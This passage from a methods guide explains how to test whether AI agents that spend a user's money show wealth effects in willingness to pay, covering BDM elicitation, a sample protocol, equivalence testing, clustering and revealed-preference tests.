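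In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to an explicit budget. In their tasks, a local keyword search costs 18 units, a web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. They assume a rational agent maximizes a fixed reward for a correct answer minus a constant times its spending, subject to its budget. Such an agent is quasilinear with a spending limit, so its use of an expensive tool should change only when the budget becomes large enough to cover it. GPT-5.4 took the more expensive route 0% of the time when its budget was too small to cover it, and only 3% of the time when the budget was large enough.

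Neither figure is much evidence about wealth effects. With the small budget, the agent could not afford the expensive route, so the limit alone could have caused a rise. The lack of a rise isn't evidence of quasilinear preferences either, because GPT-5.4 never used the deep-research tool on the 115 tasks that required it. An experimenter needs a good that the agent buys at some prices and refuses at others.

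Every endowment should be several times larger than the highest price, so that the budget never limits the answer. The highest price should be well above what the agent will pay at a typical endowment. In Alexander and Kling's study, the highest price of $3,000 was too low. At an income of $200,000, many of the models' answers were above it, so the size of the increase in WTP was unknown. The experimenter can run a short pilot to estimate the agent's WTP before fixing the prices and endowments.

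Only the endowment should differ between the conditions. Each question should be asked in a new conversation with no memory of earlier answers. Otherwise, a model that has just offered 40 may repeat that figure to be consistent, or offer more because the conversation shows that its balance has grown. Alexander and Kling collected some of the answers they compared about a week apart, and they warn that two of their models may have changed in between because the developers offered them only under undated names. It is better to use a dated version of the model and mix all the endowments in random order over a short period.

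### The question format

With an open question, the researcher asks for the highest price the model would pay. This takes one call and gives a number, but the number can be unreliable. In Alexander and Kling's study, letting the model reason before it answered multiplied the open answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.8 and those of GPT-4o by 2.3. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year at an income of $100,000, yet it voted yes every time on a tax of $3,000 at an income of $75,000.

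Listing the prices in a single prompt and asking for a yes or no to each also takes little compute, and it shows directly where the model switches from buying to refusing. But the rows may influence one another, and a model could switch near the middle of the list because that looks reasonable.

With repeated yes/no choices, the experimenter offers each price in a separate conversation. The WTP is the price at which half the answers are yes. This method needs the most calls, but each call requires only a simple decision, and the answers show how noisy the decisions are. The main danger is that a model may tend to say yes, or to choose whichever option comes first, regardless of the price. Wang and colleagues observed large position biases in several models. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" first and acknowledge that a bias towards yes could explain why some models accepted nearly every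 tax. Experimenters should use both orders and label the options neutrally.

An experimenter who can see the model's next-token probabilities can replace many draws with one call. Buchanan and Foster show that when a model must state its choice in a single token, it selects the token by the same rule as the conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. The scores the model assigns to the options can then serve as measures of their utility. *Social Priors* reads choices from first-token probabilities and shows every pair in both orders. This method excludes written reasoning, so it measures what Buchanan and Foster call a model's default preference before it reasons.

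The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure gives the agent a reason to state its true WTP. The agent states a price b, and the experimenter then draws a random price q. The agent buys the good at price q if q is at or below b, and otherwise buys nothing. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) defines the procedure this way, with q drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

The best answer is the agent's WTP, p. Suppose p is 6. If the agent states 9 and the draw falls between 6 and 9, it buys the good for more than the good is worth to it. If it states 4 and the draw falls between 4 and 6, it misses a purchase it would have wanted. For any other draw, the misstatement makes no difference, because b determines whether the agent buys, not the price it pays.

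This argument also works for an agent with a wealth effect. As long as it prefers more money to less, buying at any price below its WTP at its current endowment is better than not buying, and buying at any higher price is worse. The test depends on this, because a procedure that gave only quasilinear agents a reason to state their true WTP would be useless for testing whether an agent is quasilinear. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) adds that an agent's attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because stating p is at least as good as any alternative for every possible draw.

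The penalty for a small error is tiny, though. If the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $20, an agent with a WTP of $6 that states $7 has a 5% chance of overpaying by an average of 50 cents, which is an expected loss of 2.5 cents.

People often misstate their values under BDM. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023), participants sold a virtual object whose value they knew. Very few stated the price that would maximise their earnings, but their prices rose with the object's value. This suggests the method is more reliable for comparisons than for exact amounts. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* reports growing evidence that people's stated WTP also depends on the distribution of the random price. The range of the draw should therefore be the same at every endowment, because a range that grew with the endowment could produce a wealth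 effect by itself.

Experimenters sometimes describe the procedure without carrying it out. Participants in *Artificial Aesthetics* stated values of up to $15 for the use of a piece of text, but no payments followed. *PRISM-X* (2026) used BDM to ask people what they would pay for weekly subscriptions to AI models, but it could not provide the subscriptions. Before asking, it tested their understanding of the rules with two example scenarios, which would be useful for language models too. When the buyer is a language model, the experimenter can usually carry out the purchase easily, because the environment can supply a hint or cancel a task immediately.

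### Whether model bidders state their values

BDM is equivalent to a second-price auction against a rival who bids at random. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran second-price auctions with three bidders in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024). They gave each bidder a value of up to 49 for the item and told it to maximise its expected profit. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid.

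| Bidder | Average error in second-price auctions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% |
| People, reconstructed from published results | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% |

People mostly bid too much in these auctions, whereas most of the models that made errors bid too little. GPT-4o bid below its value in 81% of its inaccurate bids. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception and bid above its value in about two thirds of its inaccurate bids. Letting bidders see the results of earlier auctions did not help them learn.

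A simpler format reduces these errors. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared sealed bids with a rising price, where each bidder only has to say whether it will stay or leave. Gemma 3 27B bid on average 5.3 below its value in the sealed format but only 0.3 below with the rising price. For GPT-4o, the gap narrowed from 3.3 to 0.5. Laying out the possible payoffs in the prompt roughly halved the errors without changing the format, while asking the model to think about its opponents' beliefs made bids worse. The more capable models in the study already bid close to truthfully, so they had little room to improve.

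These results suggest that BDM can work for current reasoning models and that repeated yes/no choices are safer for weaker ones. A step-by-step format can also fail. In the rising-price auction, GPT-5-mini wrote out the correct strategy but never completed the steps, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids from it.

In both studies, the models were told what the item was worth to them, so the studies tested whether a model understands the payment rule, not whether it has a stable value of its own. An experimenter can use the same method as a control by telling the model what the good is worth and repeating the question at every endowment. If the model's bids are always 10% too low, comparing endowments is still informative. If its bids rise with the endowment while the stated value stays the same, some of the apparent wealth effect is an error.

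### A sample protocol

This protocol tests an agent that spends a user's money. The agent answers questions about the records of an invented company, such as how many crates a warehouse held on a certain day. The answer to each question appears in only one record, which the agent can buy. Before the test, the experimenter checks that the model never answers correctly without the record and always does with it. The good being bought is therefore a correct answer instead of a blank one. This good involves no risk and has no market price.

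The money is in credits worth one cent each, and the user keeps any credits the agent does not spend. The experimenter makes the prompt true by acting as the user, putting the full endowment in a real account, and paying the person who wrote the records one cent for each credit the agent spends. Large endowments cost the experimenter almost nothing, because nearly all the money stays in the account.

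| Feature | Setting |
|---|---|
| Endowments | 1,150; 3,450; 10,350; 31,050; 93,150 credits |
| Prices | 0, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 27, 41, 62, 93, 139, 197 credits |
| Wordings | Three, each with both orders of the options |
| Repetitions | Ten for each combination, using the same ten questions throughout |
| Total | 5 × 13 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 3,900 choices |

Each endowment is three times the one before, and the smallest is nearly six times the highest price. The prices exclude 10 and 100 because of the jumps that Cedro and colleagues found. The price of zero is a check on understanding, since an agent that refuses a free answer either doesn't want the good or doesn't trust the offer.

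The first wording could be: "Your user's account holds 1,150 credits, worth one cent each. The user keeps what you do not spend. You can (A) buy the record that answers this question for 27 credits or (B) leave the answer blank." The second wording gives the offer before the balance, and the third presents the same facts as an account statement. Every wording appears at every endowment, so a phrase that raises willingness to pay at all of them will not look like a wealth effect.

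The experimenter then follows these steps:

1. Run a pilot at the smallest and largest endowments. If the agent refuses nearly every price at both, put several questions in each purchase. If it accepts nearly every price at the smallest endowment, use a less important question.
2. Decide whether the model may reason before it answers, and keep that setting throughout. Testing the other setting requires a complete second run.
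3. Put the 3,900 choices in random order, and start a new conversation for each with a dated version of the model.
4. After each choice, carry it out. Update the account, supply the record if the agent bought it, and let the agent answer the question. Then ask the agent for its remaining balance.
5. Repeat the test with BDM. Ask for a price 60 times at each endowment, or 300 times in total, and draw a whole number from 1 to 197 each time. Explain the rule with two worked examples that have nothing to do with the records.
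6. Collect another 300 BDM prices as a control, telling the agent that a correct answer is worth exactly 43 credits to the user.

With 60 answers for each combination of price and endowment, the standard error of a share near one half is about 6.5 percentage points. With the ten votes in Alexander and Kling's study, it is about 15. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers to the same wording may not be. If the model bought every record in the main test, the payments would total about $1,820.

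The price at which a quasilinear agent buys half the time would be the same at all five endowments. An agent that would spend a fixed share of its money, and pay 20 credits at the smallest endowment, would pay 60 at the second and 180 at the third. At the two largest endowments it would accept every price on the list, so the experimenter would learn only that its WTP was above 197.

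## Estimating how willingness to pay changes with the endowment

The sample protocol produces 300 stated prices and 3,900 yes/no choices. The experimenter can summarise either set with the wealth elasticity of WTP, which is the percentage change in WTP when the endowment rises by 1%. A quasilinear agent has an elasticity of zero. Estimates will almost never be exactly zero, so the experimenter needs a rule for deciding when an estimate is close enough to zero.

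### Stated prices

For stated prices, the experimenter fits the line

ln WTP = a + b ln m,

where m is the endowment and the slope b is the wealth elasticity. The linear and exponential agents from the earlier comparison pay the same at every endowment, so b is 0. The logarithmic agent pays a fixed share of its money, so b is 1. If b were 0.5, an agent with four times the money would pay twice as much.

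Human surveys give a rough benchmark. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, compared average income with average WTP for benefits from nature across 396 studies. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity ranged from about 0.4 for water purification to 0.9 for spiritual and religious values. At 0.6, a hundredfold rise in income multiplies WTP by about 16. These estimates are based on income instead of wealth and on comparisons between different groups of people, so they don't show how one person's WTP would change with a larger endowment.

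A straight-line fit can miss a wealth effect that changes direction. If WTP were 20, 26 and 20 at endowments of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the slope of WTP on log endowment would be zero, even though the agent would pay 30% more at the middle endowment. The experimenter should therefore also compare WTP at each endowment with WTP at the smallest one.

The estimate also depends on whether the experimenter averages the prices or their logarithms. Suppose an agent always states 20 at an endowment of 100, but at 10,000 it states 10 half the time and 40 half the time. The average logarithm does not change, which gives an elasticity of zero. The average price rises to 25, which gives an elasticity of about 0.05. Averaging logarithms suits an experimenter who cares about the typical answer, while averaging prices suits one who cares about the average offer over many purchases.

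### Yes/no choices

Economists faced a similar problem with surveys that ask people whether they would pay a given price. Hanemann (1984), in *Welfare Evaluations in Contingent Valuation Experiments with Discrete Responses*, addressed how to formulate statistical models of the answers so that they are consistent with utility maximisation. For an agent with endowment m that can buy a good at price p, one such model is

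P(buy) = L(k[v + h(m − p) − h(m)]).

Here h is the utility of money, v is the value of the good on the same scale, and L is the logistic function, L(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The expression in square brackets is the gain in utility from buying. The agent's WTP is the price p at which this gain is zero, and at that price it buys half the time. The constant k measures how consistently the agent follows its preferences. The agent chooses almost at random when k is close to zero and nearly always takes the better option when k is very large.

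If h is linear, h(m) = m and the gain is v + (m − p) − m, which equals v − p. The model becomes

P(buy) = L(k[v − p]),

and the endowment no longer matters. If h is logarithmic, the gain is v + ln(1 − p/m), which depends only on the share of its money that the agent would spend. That agent responds to a price of 20 with an endowment of 1,000 exactly as it responds to a price of 200 with 10,000.

The next table shows the share of offers at 27 credits that three invented agents each accept at each of the protocol's five endowments. All three have a WTP of 20 credits at the smallest endowment.

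| Utility of money | 1,150 | 3,450 | 10,350 | 31,050 | 93,150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Square root | 20% | 71% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

At the largest endowment, the square-root agent's WTP is 181 credits and the logarithmic agent's is 1,620, but they accept almost the same share of offers at 27 credits. An offer that an agent nearly always accepts reveals little about its WTP. Buchanan and Foster show that the information in a choice is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of acceptance, and is largest when the agent is indifferent. One choice with a 50% chance of acceptance therefore gives about as much information as 13 choices with a 98% chance.

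To estimate the curvature, the experimenter can assume that h(m) = m^(1−γ)/(1−γ) and find the values of γ, v and k that make the observed answers most probable. Linear utility corresponds to γ = 0 and logarithmic utility to γ = 1. When the price is small compared with the endowment, WTP is approximately v·m^γ, so γ is close to the wealth elasticity of WTP. It describes purchases without risk and need not match the agent's relative risk aversion in gambles.

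A simpler version estimates the elasticity directly:

P(buy) = L(k[a + b ln m − ln p]).

The agent buys half the time when ln p = a + b ln m, the same line as for stated prices. To estimate b, the experimenter can run a logistic regression of the choices on ln m and ln p, then divide the coefficient on ln m by the negative of the coefficient on ln p. The regression leaves out offers at a price of zero because ln 0 is undefined.

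The value of k may also change with the endowment. Suppose the linear agent's k falls from 0.2 at the smallest endowment to 0.05 at the largest because the larger number makes its choices less consistent. It would then accept 20% of offers at 27 credits with the smallest endowment and 41% with the largest, although its WTP is 20 at both. The experimenter can avoid mistaking this for a wealth effect by testing several prices at each endowment and estimating k separately for each.

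These statistical models don't work for every set of answers. Reusens and colleagues could not get meaningful estimates from several smaller language models, which often picked the first option regardless of what it was or appeared to prefer higher prices. When they told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget, it always chose the cheaper hotel room, so they had no trade-off to measure. An experimenter should check that the share of purchases falls as the price rises before calculating an elasticity.

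### Answer tokens and repeated samples

When the model answers with a single token whose probability is visible, one call gives the log-odds of buying, ln(P/(1 − P)). A model that gives "buy" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2 has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. The simpler model above then becomes a straight line,

log-odds = k[a + b ln m − ln p],

and an ordinary linear regression on ln m and ln p is enough. Several tokens may spell the same answer, such as "A" with and without a space before it, so Buchanan and Foster add up their probabilities.

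Swapping the options and taking half the difference between the two log-odds removes position bias. Suppose the log-odds of A over B are 1.8 when A means "buy" and 0.6 when B means "buy". The preference for buying is (1.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.6, and the preference for the first option is 1.2. The correction can matter a great deal. Reusens and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would pay HK$116 extra for a harbour view with the hotel rooms in one order and HK$365 with the order swapped.

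When the probabilities are hidden, the experimenter has to ask the same question many times and count the purchases. The logistic regression then estimates the same b from the counts. Sampling is also necessary when the model reasons before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice before the answer token. The token's probability therefore does not measure how often a new attempt would end in the same choice.

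The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affects k. For a single-token choice between two options, doubling the temperature halves k but leaves b unchanged. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise. At zero, a 51% chance of a yes becomes a certain yes and a 49% chance becomes a certain no. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rounding triples the variance between questions.

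### Testing that a wealth effect is small

An ordinary significance test can't show that an agent is quasilinear. It assumes that b is zero and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If the answers are few or noisy, they may not contradict it even when b is large. Economists often overlook this. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from leading journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates were too imprecise or too large to rule out effects above a lenient threshold.

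An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the elasticity differs from zero by at least some margin. The experimenter fixes the margin before collecting the data, estimates b and its standard error, and calculates a 90% confidence interval. The agent passes only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so it corresponds to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) gives a short proof that passing both tests is the same as having the interval inside the margin.

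Here is an invented example. An agent's mean WTP is 20.0, 20.6 and 21.2 at endowments of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Because the endowments are evenly spaced in logarithms, the slope depends only on the first and last:

b = (ln 21.2 − ln 20.0)/(ln 10,000 − ln 100) = 0.058/4.605 ≈ 0.013.

The 90% interval is b ± 1.645 standard errors when there are many independent observations. The table applies a margin of 0.05 to this estimate with two different standard errors, and to two other invented results.

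| Elasticity | Standard error | 90% interval | Result with a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 0.01 | −0.004 to 0.029 | Passes |
| 0.013 | 0.1 | −0.15 to 0.18 | Fails: inconclusive |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.022 to 0.038 | Passes, with a small wealth effect |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.44 to 0.76 | Fails: wealth effect above the margin |

An ordinary test would find no significant slope in either of the first two rows, but only the first is good evidence that the agent is close to quasilinear. In the second, the elasticity could plausibly be 0.15, in which case WTP would double if the endowment rose a hundredfold. Fitzgerald recommends that researchers call such results inconclusive.

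An agent that passes may still have a small wealth effect. With an elasticity of 0.05, a hundredfold rise in the endowment multiplies WTP by 100^0.05, or about 1.26. An agent that would pay 20 credits at the smallest endowment would pay about 25 at the largest. Whether a 26% change is tolerable depends on the mechanism the agent will take part in.

Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, note that a margin that is too small greatly reduces the chance of passing the test, while one that is too large makes the claim meaningless. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing the interval could always make it wide enough to pass. Fitzgerald suggests asking independent experts or stakeholders for the smallest effect they would care about. For a purchasing agent, the principal would be an obvious person to ask.

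The experimenter should also check beforehand that the estimate will be precise enough to pass the test. With a margin of 0.05, no estimate can pass if its standard error is above about 0.03. An 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of about 0.017 if the true elasticity is zero, and about 0.012 if it is 0.02.

Knopov and Shvai describe a test of whether two ways of training a model give average scores within 0.01 of each other. With two training runs per method, the averages differed by less than 0.006, but the result was inconclusive. Knopov and Shvai calculate that an experiment this small would pass only about 3% of the time, and that it would need about 12 runs per method for an 80% chance of passing even if the methods were identical.

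### Clustering by wording and by good

If the protocol's 300 stated prices were independent and their logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.4 at each endowment, the standard error of b would be about 0.015. That would probably be precise enough, but repeated answers to one prompt are not independent. Asking the same question a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that question, but gives little information about how it would answer a differently worded one.

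Statisticians deal with this by grouping related answers into clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how much information an average loses when answers within a cluster are correlated. If each cluster has n answers and the correlation between answers in the same cluster is ρ, the design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1). Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would estimate the average equally precisely.

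*The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for flattery and excessive agreement, using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation within prompts was only 0.171, but the design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The confidence intervals in its main results were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for clusters tripled the standard error.

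Repeating the same prompts can remove only part of the variance of the average, because the rest comes from differences between questions. In Miller's example, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. When the experimenter reads the log-odds directly, repetition does not help, and only new wordings or goods provide more evidence.

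Because the protocol uses every wording at every endowment, the main concern is whether the slope, b, differs between wordings. A simple way to measure this is to estimate b separately for each wording, then calculate the mean of those estimates and its standard error.

Suppose three wordings give elasticities of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.03. Their average is 0.013, with a standard error of about 0.009. With only three estimates, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.92 instead of 1.645, so the interval runs from −0.012 to 0.039, which is within a margin of ±0.05. If the elasticities were −0.03, 0.01 and 0.06, the average would be the same, but the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.09. The test would then be inconclusive, no matter how many times the experimenter had asked each question.

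The right clusters depend on the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them in one cluster. By the same rule, if the experimenter wanted to draw conclusions about goods in general, all the answers about one good would form a cluster. When every wording appears with every good, answers are related by wording and by good, so the experimenter should cluster by both and, at a minimum, use the larger of the two standard errors.

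Three wordings give too few clusters for the usual corrections. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20, tests at the nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. In an equivalence test, a false positive means passing an agent whose wealth effect is too large. Instead of asking ten questions in each of three wordings, the experimenter could write thirty questions, each in its own wording, and use every one at all five endowments, all thirteen prices and both orders. This would provide thirty clusters from the same 3,900 choices.

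### The price grid

A coarse list of prices can miss a small wealth effect. The protocol's prices include 18 and 27 but nothing between them. Suppose a model always buys when the price is below its WTP and always refuses when it is above. If its WTP rose from 20.0 to 21.2, it would still accept 18 and refuse 27, and the estimated elasticity would be zero. Its WTP could even rise from just above 18 to just below 27 without changing a single answer. Over the protocol's 81-fold range of endowments, that would be an elasticity of

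ln(27/18)/ln 81 ≈ 0.09,

which is nearly twice the margin of 0.05. The grid alone would make the test inconclusive for such a model.

Steps of 10%, which Cedro and colleagues used, would reduce the largest elasticity that could go undetected to about 0.02. The experimenter can use the pilot to find where the model switches and place closely spaced prices around that point, with a few higher ones in case WTP rises. The problem is less serious if the model's answers change gradually, because a small rise in WTP then increases the share of purchases at 18 and 27. Log-odds can also reveal a shift too small to change the model's most likely answer. Stated prices have a similar problem when a model rounds them. If the agent in the worked example rounded to the nearest 5, it would state 20 at every endowment.

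A price list that stops too low can also bias the estimated elasticity. In the protocol, the agent that spends a fixed share of its money accepts every price at the two largest endowments. If the experimenter recorded its WTP there as 197, the highest price on the list, the estimated elasticity would be 0.52 instead of 1. The experimenter should treat both values as "at least 197" or repeat the test with higher prices.

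### Goods with opposite slopes

The average elasticity across goods can be near zero even when the elasticity for each good is not. Suppose a travel-booking agent's endowment rises from 100 to 10,000, and its WTP for a taxi doubles from 20 to 40 while its WTP for a bus ticket falls from 20 to 10. The elasticities are 0.15 and −0.15, which average to zero. An experimenter who pooled the two goods might conclude that the agent was quasilinear, although it has a substantial wealth effect for both.

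The experimenter should therefore report each good separately and, if the claim covers all of them, require every one to pass. The significance level for each good can stay the same, because a single failure is enough to reject the claim, but the experiment needs more data. If ten goods each had an independent 80% chance of passing, all ten would pass only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require reducing the standard error for each good from about 0.017 to 0.013, assuming that every true elasticity is zero.

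### Refusals and zero answers

A model may state a price of zero, decline to choose, or give an answer that fits neither option. Before seeing any of these answers, the experimenter has to decide how to handle them, because the decision can change the result.

The regression cannot include prices of zero because zero has no logarithm. A common fix is to add a small amount to every price, but the result depends on the amount. Suppose a model states a price of 20 every time at an endowment of 10,000, but at 100 it states 20 only 90% of the time and zero otherwise. Adding 1 to every price gives an elasticity of 0.07, and adding 0.01 gives 0.17. It is better to report the share of zeros at each endowment and run the regression on the positive prices. If the share of zeros changes with the endowment, the regression alone cannot show that the agent is quasilinear.

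An agent may also report zero either because it places no value on the good or because it objects to the purchase or the question. Survey researchers call the second kind of answer a protest zero. In their handbook chapter on valuation surveys, Carson and Hanemann discuss how to treat such answers. An experimenter who lets the agent explain its answer can set criteria for protest zeros in advance and have someone apply them without seeing the endowment.

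Buchanan and Foster leave invalid answers out of their estimates and report how often they occur. This is reasonable if the share of invalid answers is the same at every endowment. But if a model declines to answer more often when the endowment is large, perhaps because it won't spend from a large account without the user's approval, the remaining answers may not be comparable across endowments. The experimenter can analyse the yes/no choices twice, counting every invalid answer first as a purchase and then as a decision not to buy. If the agent passes the equivalence test both times, the invalid answers do not affect the verdict.

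## Testing quasilinearity from purchases at several prices and budgets

To estimate a wealth elasticity, the experimenter has to assume a formula for how WTP depends on the endowment. Economists can also test for quasilinear preferences without assuming one. They record what an agent buys at several prices and budgets, then check whether any quasilinear utility function could explain all the purchases. This approach is part of revealed preference theory, which uses people's purchases to infer their preferences.

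### Purchases that no utility function can explain

Most revealed-preference tests check whether any utility function, quasilinear or not, could explain the purchases. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give an example of purchases that no utility function could explain. We call their two goods apples and pears. A shopper buys 1 apple and 2 pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2. When apples cost $2 and pears $1, she buys 2 apples and 1 pear. She spends $5 each time, though the other basket would have cost only $4. Her first purchase implies that she prefers the first basket, and her second implies the opposite.

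An agent reveals a preference for one basket over another if it buys the first when it could have afforded the second. The preference is strict if the second would have cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of these preferences that leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict preference. By Afriat's theorem, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them.

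An agent can satisfy GARP and still have a large wealth effect. Suppose an agent always spends half its money on a good. At a price of 1 credit with an endowment of 10, it buys 5 units and keeps 5 credits. At a price of 2 with an endowment of 40, it buys 10 units and keeps 20 credits. We can treat the credits it keeps as a second good with a price of 1. With 40 credits, the agent could have afforded the first combination, which would have cost 15, so it prefers the second. With 10 credits, it could not have afforded the second, which would have cost 30. These preferences contain no cycle, so the purchases satisfy GARP. An agent that maximises the product of units bought and credits kept would make both purchases.

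### Cyclical monotonicity

A quasilinear agent chooses the quantity x that maximises U(x) − px, where U(x) is the value of x in money and p is the price. If it buys xₜ at price pₜ, then xₜ must be at least as good at that price as the quantity it buys in the next observation:

U(xₜ) − pₜxₜ ≥ U(xₜ₊₁) − pₜxₜ₊₁.

Rearranging gives

pₜ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) ≥ U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ).

Now add up these inequalities around a cycle, in which the first observation follows the last. Every U appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the right-hand side is zero:

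Σ pₜ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) ≥ 0.

This condition is cyclical monotonicity, and it must hold for every cycle of observations. Lanier and colleagues credit Brown and Calsamiglia (2007) with showing that it is also sufficient, meaning that if no cycle has a negative sum, some quasilinear utility function explains all the purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) surveys many models of utility maximisation for which ruling out cycles is likewise necessary and sufficient.

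For the agent that spends half its money, the sum is

1 × (10 − 5) + 2 × (5 − 10) = 5 − 10 = −5,

so its preferences are not quasilinear. The reason is easy to see from the value of the extra five units. With 10 credits, the agent turned them down at a cost of 5, so they were worth at most 5 to it. With 40 credits, it bought them at a cost of 10, so they were worth at least 10. A quasilinear agent would value them equally on both occasions.

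Here too, a budget limit can look like a wealth effect. A quasilinear agent might want 20 units at a price of 1 and 10 units at a price of 2. If it has only 5 credits when the price is 1, it buys 5 units at that price and 10 at the higher price, and fails the test. A budget limit can't explain why the agent that spends half its money fails, because it bought only 5 units when its 10 credits would have paid for 10.

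With a single good, cyclical monotonicity means that the agent never buys more at a higher price, whatever its endowments. With several goods, the experimenter also has to check longer cycles. Castillo and Freer (2022), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, treat each observation as a point in a network and each comparison as a link with a weight. If no cycle has a negative total weight, the lowest-weight paths through the network give a value for every quantity the agent bought, and those values explain its choices.

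### Why prices and endowments must vary together

This test cannot detect a violation of quasilinearity if only the endowment changes. If the price is p both times, the sum is p(x₂ − x₁) + p(x₁ − x₂), which is always zero. The next table shows what the agent that spends half its money buys at two prices and two endowments.

| Endowment | Units at a price of 1 | Units at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|
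| 10 credits | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 credits | 20 | 10 |

At a price of 1, the agent buys four times as much when it has four times the money, but it passes the test because a quasilinear agent could have done the same. If the 15 extra units were worth exactly 15 credits to a quasilinear agent, it would be indifferent between the two quantities and might happen to choose the larger one when it had more money. The test allows for this coincidence, although it is unlikely.

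Only one of the six pairs in the table has a negative sum. It consists of the purchase of 5 units at the low price with the small endowment and the purchase of 10 units at the high price with the large endowment. Combining the large endowment with the low price would hide the wealth effect, because any agent is likely to buy more when it is richer and the good is cheaper.

The endowment also has to rise enough to outweigh the effect of the higher price. For an agent with a wealth elasticity of 0.05, an 81-fold rise in the endowment increases purchases by about 25%. If its purchases are inversely proportional to the price, a price rise of more than 25% cancels this increase and the agent passes the test. The best design for finding small wealth effects therefore combines widely spaced endowments with closely spaced prices.

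The sample protocol's yes/no choices already cover every combination of price and endowment. The experimenter can set x to 1 if the agent usually buys and 0 if it usually refuses. An agent fails if it refuses one price at a small endowment and accepts a higher price at a large one. For example, an agent might have a WTP of 20 credits at the smallest endowment and 60 at the next. It would refuse a price of 27 at the smallest endowment and accept 41 at the next, so the sum would be 27 × (1 − 0) + 41 × (0 − 1) = −14.

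However, this test is less sensitive than a regression. If the agent's WTP rose from just above 18 to just below 41 over the protocol's full range of endowments, its answer would change only at a price of 27. Both observations would have the same price, so the agent would pass despite a wealth elasticity of almost 0.19. The test is most useful for rejecting quasilinearity without relying on a formula, and a pass is weaker evidence of quasilinearity than a narrow confidence interval around zero.

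### A laboratory test with people

Castillo and Freer tested 65 undergraduates at Texas A&M University in 2021. The students typed in tables from Peru's 1876 census, and a task counted as complete only when its totals matched. After a practice task, each student chose one contract from each of 20 menus. Each menu had ten contracts, which set the payments for completing one to ten tasks. In one menu, the payments were $5.39 for one task, $17.67 for five and $22.42 for ten, so each extra task paid less than the one before. The researchers then drew one menu at random, and the student carried out the contract chosen from it. Students earned $15 on average.

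The good in this experiment is free time, which the students gave up money to keep. Wages were nonlinear, so there was no single price per task. Castillo and Freer therefore adapted cyclical monotonicity to compare the pay each menu offered for the number of tasks a student chose from it with the pay it offered for the number the same student chose from another menu.

Only 11 students' choices fitted any of the theories perfectly, and all 11 chose the same number of tasks every time. To allow for mistakes, Castillo and Freer used the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that a theory can explain. They compared the students with 400,000 simulated subjects who picked contracts from each menu at random, in the same proportions as the students had. A student passed if less than 5% of random choosers would score as well. For the stricter theories, the comparison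 group included only random choosers who had passed the broader test.

| Theory | Average share of choices explained | Students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 77% | 50 of 65 (77%) |
| Quasilinear | 73% | 43 of those 50 (86%) |
| Convex | 74% | 41 of those 50 (82%) |
| Quasilinear and convex | 63% | 24 of the 43 quasilinear students (56%) |

Convexity means, roughly, that a person requires at least as much extra pay for each additional task as for the one before. Many students' choices were consistent with quasilinearity or convexity but not with both, so assuming convexity in the test would have understated the support for quasilinearity.

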